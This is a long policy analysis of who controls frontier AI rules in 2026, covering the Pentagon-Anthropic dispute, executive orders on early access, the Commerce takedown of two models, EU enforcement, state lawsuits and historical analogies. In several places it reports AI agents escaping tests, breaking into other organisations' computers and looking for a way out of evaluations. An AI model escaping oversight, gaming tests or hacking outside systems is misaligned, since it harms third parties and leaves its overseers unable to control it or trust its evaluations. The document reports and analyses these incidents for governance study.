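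Self-interest would not settle the question of capture, as the aviation industry's request for federal rules in the 1920s showed. Carpenter and Moss's test can be applied only to an actual policy, and no such federal law exists yet, so for now both sides are arguing about intentions. The critics have interests too. Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that some corporate accusations of capture seemed to serve the accuser. Investors in small AI companies have a reason to oppose costly rules.

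History gives the companies some support. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology industry has rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. The paper predicts that an AI regulator will also face pressure from other groups, such as lawyers, universities and media companies whose work AI threatens. But the industry's record comes from years when it mostly wanted to be left alone, and Anthropic is now asking for something very different.

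The scope of the bills would be better evidence. SB 53 spares companies below $500 million in revenue from its main duties, so it can hardly be a barrier to start-ups. Sacks's objection would be much weaker if the large developers supported a similar exemption in federal law, and somewhat stronger if they pressed for the same audits on every small custom model. Pressing for those audits would still be mixed evidence, because safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

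A second kind of evidence is whether companies back actual bills. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 fifteen months later. Brockman helped fund a political group that in late 2025 began campaigning against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, and a year later he co-wrote the call for limits. Anthropic has backed more of the bills, but in 2024 it asked California to weaken pre-harm enforcement, and it now wants an agency that can act before harm occurs. The risks grew a great deal in those two years, which could explain the change. The amendments each company's lobbyists request in private would be better evidence than its essays.

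Caution is harder to fake when it slows the company's own work. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The waiting period it wants in law is four to six times as long, as one would expect if it would accept a long wait only when its competitors had to wait too. A mandatory wait would also do the most to slow the company with the best model for research, which is an odd thing for a market leader to request if it aims to stay ahead. On the other hand, the announcement came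 less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for caution was valuable to it.

Anthropic's stock market debut also makes it possible to test whether investors expect safety laws to protect the leading developers. Economists could track its share price on days when a bill unexpectedly advances or stalls, and compare it with the funding that small developers raise. If investors expect the law to protect the leaders, the shares should rise as the bill's chances improve, while funding for small developers should fall. A fall in the shares would suggest that investors see the law as a constraint. A rise alone would be weak evidence of protection, since investors might also think a company is worth more if its rivals are less likely to cause a disaster.

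## Government, court and voter action on AI in 2026

Developers supplied much of the text of the state safety laws and the September accord, but in 2026 officials overruled them several times, at least temporarily. Two things prompted most of these decisions. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Then, from July, several companies disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' computers. These were focusing events, meaning accidents or scandals that suddenly make a risk a political issue. The year's first clash, however, was over a contract rather than an accident.

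### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused on the second day. Hegseth then declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

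Anthropic sued in two courts. Over the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work they thought the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic is considering a further appeal.

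Anthropic's contract terms set rules for how the military could use AI, and the company lost the power to set those rules for the Pentagon. The change has lasted so far, but it is narrow, because Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer and kept the same prohibitions. The government used its buying power similarly against the airlines in 1934, but Anthropic, unlike the airlines, could do without the contract.

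### An order on early access

The Mythos announcement put the testing of new models on the White House's agenda. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to the Food and Drug Administration's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

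The May draft of Trump's executive order on AI gave the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days, so the officials got 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut.

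Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes how the order is supposed to work. The National Security Agency measures a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, then the two choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date for public release, so a model could stay within that group indefinitely. The Treasury and other agencies had to design the details "with AI developers", and the order mentions no other participants.

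Just Security concludes that the arrangement suits the leading companies, which can use a partnership with the White House to keep smaller rivals out. This fits Stigler's theory of regulation. Ten days later, however, the government took two of Anthropic's most advanced models off the market. That is hard to describe as protecting a leading company, although Anthropic's competitors may have gained from it.

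The June order shifted less power to officials than the May draft would have. They gained a say over the agenda and shared the drafting with developers, but got no legal right to block a release.

### Two models taken offline

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including people in the United States and the company's foreign employees. The order was based on export controls, which normally keep American technology from foreign buyers. An online service cannot easily verify each customer's nationality, and Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone.

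Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the order would have this effect and wanted it. According to an official quoted by Axios, the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The administration apparently worried that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, might let unapproved users exploit Fable's hacking abilities. Transformer thinks governments probably should be able to stop dangerous models, but it called this order arbitrary. The government had set no threshold in advance, and its feud with Anthropic made its motives hard to judge.

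Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after the government had blocked them for 19 days. No American official had previously used the power to do so against a frontier developer, and the government kept that power after lifting the block.

OpenAI's next release suggests that other developers had noticed. On 26 June the company offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access until the government asked for a limited preview. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

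Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. Bachrach and Baratz would call this power only if OpenAI complied because it feared a sanction. Altman had welcomed the June order, so he may have been partly willing. But his public regret, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, suggests power more than willingness.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing regime. But it argues that the government now sets the standards a powerful model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it, and that these powers together amount to licensing. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, used the same label in October.

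In early August the administration reportedly finished the testing framework promised in the June order, but did not publish it. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A developer might therefore learn the standard only when officials object to its model, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat two companies alike. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested. It gives no example, and it accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

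The administration says the system is voluntary. The June order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". When Trump announced the accord in September, his vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The administration is right about the law, since no federal statute requires developers to seek permission to release a model. Just Security expects that courts would quickly stop a compulsory scheme without such a law. But the critics describe what happened in June and July more accurately. In the one known case of a developer refusing a request, Anthropic lost its models for 19 days. A refusal without consequences would be good evidence that the system is voluntary.

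An ordinary licence would also give AI companies protections that they now lack. The FAA publishes the requirements for a type certificate, so an aircraft maker can plan its tests around them. The government has something like the power to refuse AI developers a certificate, but it has not published the requirements. Hoover controlled broadcasting in a similar way until Zenith challenged him in court.

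### Reporting incidents

The statement that reporting incidents is "not optional" came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in early October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its leaders added that delay and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". On 15 October the group adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and assigned an official to build a reporting system. According to the White House, the group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

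Officials had claimed the power to draft a reporting duty but had not named a statute or a penalty. California and New York already had both for the incidents their laws cover. The federal duty is broader and much less certain. Companies may well comply anyway, because the June order showed that the administration could find a legal means to act when it wanted to.

### Enforcement in Europe

The European Union planned its enforcement long before the summer's incidents. The AI Act of 2024 gave providers of general-purpose models a year to adjust to their duties before the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, powers that 高 (2026) sets out article by article in the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also restrict a model's access to the European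 market. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

This was a real transfer of the power to apply the rules, backed by statute, but it is less clear that the Commission has the capacity to use it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in from a company's blog post. The EU has also postponed its rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

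The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October it had reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked other organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that its research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission could regulate the model a company sells in Europe but not the experiment in which an earlier version escaped.

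Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies two days later. An investigation would be the first test of whether the power to apply the Act has moved in practice.

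### California's case and the nonprofits' case

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco within four days of each other both rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets a court stop conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community, as a factory's fumes might.

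Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company told the public it tested its models in secure, monitored environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a judge agrees that these statements misled people, a court can enforce a company's safety promises even when no law required it to make them. Bonta also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

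He wants orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. A judge could count differently, perhaps by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. Still, the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

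In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. His first point is about fairness and is a weak defence to a charge of deception. The case is at its first stage, and no judge has ruled on the claims.

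The nonprofits' suit, filed on 12 November, goes much further. Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and asked the court to stop the development of more advanced models. They say that five practices break the Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

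- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers;
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also call the conduct a public nuisance. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

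Bonta's case looks stronger, because he asks a judge to decide whether one company deceived people about things it had already done. The nonprofits need a judge to treat the development of superintelligence as unfair or unlawful, although Congress has not prohibited it. Their claims about the fourth and fifth practices are easier to argue, since the hacking and the escapes happened, though mostly in tests of unreleased models. If the nonprofits' suit succeeds, executives may become less frank about the risks they see. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

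Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In the attorney general's view, OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Eight more states sued in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November (Tuoi Tre News, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development*).

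After Florida's September filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company made that decision itself, and the summer's incidents may have prompted it as much as the lawsuit did. Companies that slow down together also face a legal risk. Another suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

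Courts have drawn attention to the companies' safety practices and forced the companies to answer questions, but they have not yet taken over any decision about how a developer builds or tests its models.

### Ballots and polls

On 3 November American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Most of the measures restricted construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

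These votes blocked buildings, and the restrictions will last unless the towns reverse them. They did not give voters a say over how a company tests a model. A developer can also build in another town, so a local ban delays a project and makes it more expensive but does not end it for good. The votes may affect the pace of AI development if enough other places adopt similar restrictions, since the largest models need enormous computing power.

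Opinion polls suggest much broader unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC survey published in October, found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

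Polls measure what people think about a subject when asked, but not how much it affects their vote, which is what would matter to Stigler's politician. The Democrats won back Congress on the same day as the data centre votes and have stressed the need to regulate AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their win gives them an opportunity to act, but it does not show that voters elected them to regulate AI.

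### Bills in Congress

None of the bills to regulate frontier AI has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The table adds a fourth proposal, which would prohibit some systems outright.

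| Proposal | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
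| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development |

The MONITOR Act would write into law the kind of approval that GPT-5.6 received. Companies would then face a lasting power to block releases instead of an improvised one. They might also gain published criteria and a right of appeal, if Congress included them. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A law with such safeguards could leave a developer on bad terms with the president better off than in 2026.

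Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democratic majorities would make hearings and votes easier to arrange, but a president who favours voluntary rules can veto any bill they pass. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin at the end of 2028.

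### What the developers kept

Developers still decide when to begin training a model, how large to make it and whether to use it inside the company before anyone outside sees it. The June order covers the step before a developer shares a finished model with partners. Florida and the eight other states want judges to intervene earlier, during development, but no judge has done so.

The companies also control most of the information. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the 80 or more incidents it acknowledged to Bonta's investigators, according to Xinhua. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and heavily redacted documents. European officials also depend on the companies' replies. The companies have published a good deal voluntarily, and there would have been less to investigate if they hadn't.

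Each company still writes its own safety framework, chooses most of its tests and judges the results, within the limits of the state laws and the EU's code. The September accord did not change this. VandeHei and Allen describe companies beginning to make public policy in another area, by proposing how to share the wealth they expect from AI. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI through a national investment fund, a preliminary plan that would probably need approval from Congress. The plan would give the government a financial interest in the success of a company whose releases it has begun to delay.

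## What the five histories can and cannot forecast for AI

In 2026 American officials showed that they could stop the release of an AI model, while developers kept control of training and most testing. The histories of radio, the telephone, aviation, nuclear energy and the internet make it tempting to guess that the developers will lose the rest in time. Written out, the guess has two premises and a conclusion:

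1. The builders of earlier technologies lost control over the rules under certain conditions.
2. AI meets those conditions.
3. AI developers will therefore lose control over their rules.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

In all five histories some group of builders lost some power over the rules, but few lost all of it. Aircraft makers still certify much of their own work, and the internet's engineers still draft its protocols. Software companies largely beat the government over encryption in 2000. So the record supports the claim that builders usually lose at least one of the four powers, as AI developers arguably already have, but not the claim that they lose control altogether.

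The conditions are harder to pin down, because anyone can find a pattern in a set of cases after learning how they ended. Four conditions recur often enough to be worth checking:

| Condition | Earlier example | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can apply pressure without a new law | Roosevelt's government cancelled the airlines' mail contracts | Partly. Export controls took two Anthropic models offline, but losing the Pentagon's business did not change the company's terms |
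| Some builders gain when others lose | Network Solutions kept .com when the engineers lost the root | Yes. A delay to one developer's model helps its rivals |
| Officials can reach a single point of control | The internet's root zone | Yes for models that run only on a company's computers, no for models that anyone can download |
| The public is paying attention | Three Mile Island | Yes, though it is unclear how many people will vote on the issue |

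AI meets most of these conditions, at least where a few companies sell access to models they run themselves. But the telephone industry met them too, from about 1913, and AT&T kept most of its control for another half century. The conditions make a loss of control possible, but they don't predict when it will happen.

### Counting the years

One simple way to get a date is to count the years from a technology's first commercial or public use to the first national statute governing it. Internet names had no comparable statute, so their count ends in the year the US government backed a reorganisation.

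| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | 1920, KDKA goes on air | 1927, Radio Act | 7 |
| Telephone | 1878, first commercial exchange | 1910, federal power over interstate rates | 32 |
| Aviation | 1918, regular air mail | 1926, Air Commerce Act | 8 |
| Atomic energy | 1945, the bomb | 1946, Atomic Energy Act | 1 |
| Internet names | 1983, domain name system | 1998, reorganisation that led to ICANN | 15 |

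The intervals are 1, 7, 8, 15 and 32 years, so the median is 8. An eight-year interval from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 puts the first American statute on frontier AI in late 2030.

The answer moves a long way when the clocks start or stop elsewhere:

| Change to the clocks | Intervals in order | Median | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 7, 8, 15, 32 | 8 | Late 2030 |
| Stop the telephone's clock at the 1984 break-up | 1, 7, 8, 15, 106 | 8 | Late 2030 |
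| Leave out atomic energy | 7, 8, 15, 32 | 11.5 | Mid-2034 |
| Stop every clock at a loss that leading builders fought | 15, 16, 17, 21, 106 | 17 | Late 2039 |
| Start every clock at the invention | 8, 16, 23, 24, 34 | 23 | Around 1980 |

Using the break-up of AT&T as the end point adds 74 years to the telephone's interval. The average rises from 12.6 years to 27.4, but the median does not change because the telephone's interval was already the longest. There is a good reason to leave out atomic energy, since its builders had almost no control to lose.

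The most relevant measure may count only losses the builders opposed, which excludes aviation's 1926 law because the industry wanted it. The period before such a loss then ends in 1941 for broadcasting, with the network rules, and in 1934 for aviation, with the forced split between airlines and aircraft factories. For nuclear power, it runs from 1954, when Congress admitted private companies, to the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971.

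Counting from the invention does not give a sensible forecast for AI. The radio interval runs from Marconi's patent in 1896 to the licensing law of 1912, and the others start with Bell's patent in 1876, the Wrights' first flight in 1903, the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the publication of the internet's core protocols in 1974. But AI became a serious field of research in the 1950s, so a 23-year interval would have ended around 1980. The forecast can shift by decades depending on when someone decides AI "really" began.

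Even the unaltered figures allow a wide range. If AI were a sixth draw from the same pool, its interval would be equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest of the six, so it would have a one in six chance of exceeding the telephone's 32 years. Four years have passed without a federal statute, so AI's interval cannot be as short as atomic energy's.

How long regulation takes also depends on who regulates. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. International bodies have taken longer. The historian Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, more than a decade after the Second World War. A new statute is also an imperfect sign that builders have lost control, since officials blocked Anthropic's models without one.

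### Five famous and related cases

The five cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Hoover's department handled both radio and aviation, and Congress passed the laws governing them within ten months of each other. The FCC regulated both broadcasting and the telephone. AT&T sold a radio station to RCA, ran a nuclear weapons laboratory and agreed to use the Clipper chip. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States, which has unusually active courts, and the comparisons with Britain, France and China showed how much the country matters.

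The list is also biased toward famous cases, because historians write about a technology's rules when people fought over them. A technology whose builders kept quiet control for a century is less likely to be included. Cases that have not ended also tend to be left out. For example, engineers have drafted the internet's core protocols for more than fifty years, and no state has taken over. Adding the internet as a sixth case, with an interval of "more than 50" years, raises the median from 8 years to 11.5.

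Including genetic engineering would change the comparison again. Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in the RAND Corporation report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that they might create microbes that caused cancer, and they voluntarily stopped some experiments. In 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Government guidelines followed their recommendations. In this case, the builders raised the issue, supplied the content of the rules and kept much of their freedom.

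Vermeer attributes Asilomar's success to a small community that agreed on a narrow set of technical risks. Agreement was weaker when gene editing raised ethical questions, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of his country's rules. A public call in 2023 to pause AI development fared even worse, as many of its own signatories ignored it. AI therefore looks more like the gene-editing dispute than like Asilomar.

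Vermeer acknowledges choosing the four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them. This makes the sample reasonable for checking popular analogies but poor for estimating how often builders lose control of the rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also qualifies its comparisons. It uses the oil and tobacco industries to show how companies misrepresented data while governments were deciding what to do, but says it is not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

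### What an analogy is good for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists the familiar objections that there is only one nuclear history, that nobody can rerun it with a different policy, and that the surviving records may be biased. Her main finding is that many of the works don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some identify mistakes to avoid, and some use bold proposals from the 1940s to make bold proposals for AI respectable.

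The histories seem most useful as warnings. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had defeated the Manhattan Project's secrecy, and concluded that an AI laboratory should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve its lead. That advice is sound if AI secrets leak about as easily as nuclear ones, even if AI is otherwise unlike a bomb. Forecasting who will control the rules requires the two technologies to be much more alike.

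Vermeer deals with this by making the forecast conditional. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear governance is a useful model. If it poses little risk, the internet's private standards bodies are the useful model. If it is dangerous but cheap, Vermeer prefers the genetic engineering model and warns against repeating the government's attempt to control encryption. The incidents of 2026 make the low-risk case hard to defend for the most capable AI systems. Both of the other cases now apply, because a few companies train very expensive systems while others give away somewhat less capable ones.

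### Where AI differs

**Dependence on private firms.** The US government owned the wartime nuclear laboratories, but it buys its most capable AI from companies. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that each side can strengthen or weaken the other, so the relationship is not a simple contest. A state can subsidise a developer or cut off its electricity, and a developer can equip an army or threaten to move abroad. Their examples show that both sides have such powers, but not which side usually prevails.

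The telephone is a partial precedent, since the Pentagon's reliance on Bell helped AT&T avoid a breakup in 1956. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that dependence also makes officials less willing to let a supplier set conditions. Military work may therefore protect AI companies' size and income while reducing their control over how the military uses their technology.

**Speed.** Amodei argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. If he is right, a lag of eight years would matter far more for AI than it did for aviation. But officials can also move faster, as when President Trump signed his order on early access about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Historical comparisons can also become outdated as AI advances. Hatz notes that researchers have already moved from the physics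 of the 1940s to later arms control, and that the best analogy may change before anyone finishes studying it.

**Models that anyone can download.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that other people can run and alter the model. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that open and Chinese models are only a few months behind the leaders. If the gap is three months and the government holds back a new American model for 90 days, people could be downloading a similarly capable model from elsewhere by the time the American one is released.

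Open weights, like encryption, leave officials with no central point to control. They also weaken the builders, who cannot enforce their own rules on a model running on somebody else's computer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that blocking American models will make Chinese open models more attractive to foreign customers, because Washington can't switch those models off.

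**Rivalry with China.** Nuclear history doesn't show clearly whether rivalry tightens or loosens government control. Fear of the Soviet Union helped to produce strict secrecy in 1946, but in 1954 it helped to bring in private companies. Views on AI are divided too. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government control would sacrifice the private competition that gives the United States its lead. The Cairo Review expects a Chinese breakthrough to push Washington towards tighter control.

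Rivalry also makes agreements harder. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as an attempt to lock in the American lead. China could object to an American plan to pace AI development for the same reason.

**Regulators with AI of their own.** The FAA delegated certification of the 747-400's flight computer to Boeing because its own staff did not understand the computer well enough. An AI regulator might avoid this by using AI to rerun a developer's tests and look for gaps in thousands of pages of safety documents, which would weaken the main argument for delegated certification. But the most capable models belong to the companies it regulates, and an open model, though more independent, would probably be weaker than the one under examination.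 None of the five histories has anything like this, so it is the most speculative difference on the list.

AI can also act on its own. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls reliance on older policy models an "analogy trap" because they treat AI as an instrument and miss outcomes that no single person controls. AI's ability to act can also make test results less reliable. Engineers can trust the result when they fire a dead bird into an engine because the engine doesn't look for a way out of the test, but some of the AI agents in the summer's incidents did look for one.

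Airlines, broadcasters and AT&T all asked for regulation, so AI companies that ask for it now are following precedent. The powers they offer to give up matter more than the request itself. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let an agency bar a company from deploying new models until it corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks and run their own tests, and an independent evaluator would review the results.

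Anthropic also suggests safeguards against overreach that would narrow the agency's power considerably. One would let the agency act only on listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk, so it could not block a model over a danger that its scientists had found but both the company and the evaluator had missed. Another would require the agency to sue. Anthropic still offers more than OpenAI, whose proposed evaluator could not block a release at all, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

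Unlike Vail, Anthropic does not ask for protection from competitors. The rules it proposes would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) is unfair in saying that Anthropic would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That number is the threshold at which a risk counts as catastrophic, and Anthropic's framework says that complying with it should not give a company immunity under state law.

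### Soft nationalisation and public ownership

The Cairo Review uses "soft nationalisation" to mean that the government gains control of AI companies in stages while they stay private. Officials first obtain reports and test results, then set conditions on who may use a model and when. Later they might direct classified development and claim priority access to computing power. They would seize companies outright only in a crisis or if these measures failed.

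The Review names four developments that could speed this up:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold;
- a major training run that officials learn about too late;
- military dependence on private models;
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Its account fits 2026 well, but it is hard to prove wrong, because almost any regulation counts as a step toward soft nationalisation. By that standard, even the FAA's regulation of Boeing would qualify. The more useful point is that officials can gain authority over releases without owning anything. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the US had still not settled who should make such decisions or what evidence should justify them. Some control may also pass from AI developers to the cloud companies whose computers they rent, since Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted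 officials to the flaw in Fable 5.

According to the Review, China has less need to seize companies because it can already steer them through licences, procurement and the allocation of computing power. But heavy steering could drive away the engineers China needs.

Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories but said the government might take shares in them, as it did with Intel (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview he repeated his opposition to AI regulation. A stake on those terms would earn the Treasury money but give officials little say over safety. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, which would give it a say in all their decisions.

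Advocates of full public ownership make different arguments. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that the public's collective work built AI, and that taxpayers should get the companies in return for any bailout. Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make the most detailed proposal. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, Congress would turn the companies' research into national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water utilities. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

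The R Street Institute instead expects political favouritism, regulatory capture and censorship. Its historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which the economist Alfred Kahn helped to abolish because he thought it was thoroughly captured. But the board regulated private airlines and owned none, so it is better evidence against limits on competition than against public ownership. The institute's example of U.S. Steel is more relevant. The government used a special share to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, which shows that even a small stake can carry the power to block a company's decisions.

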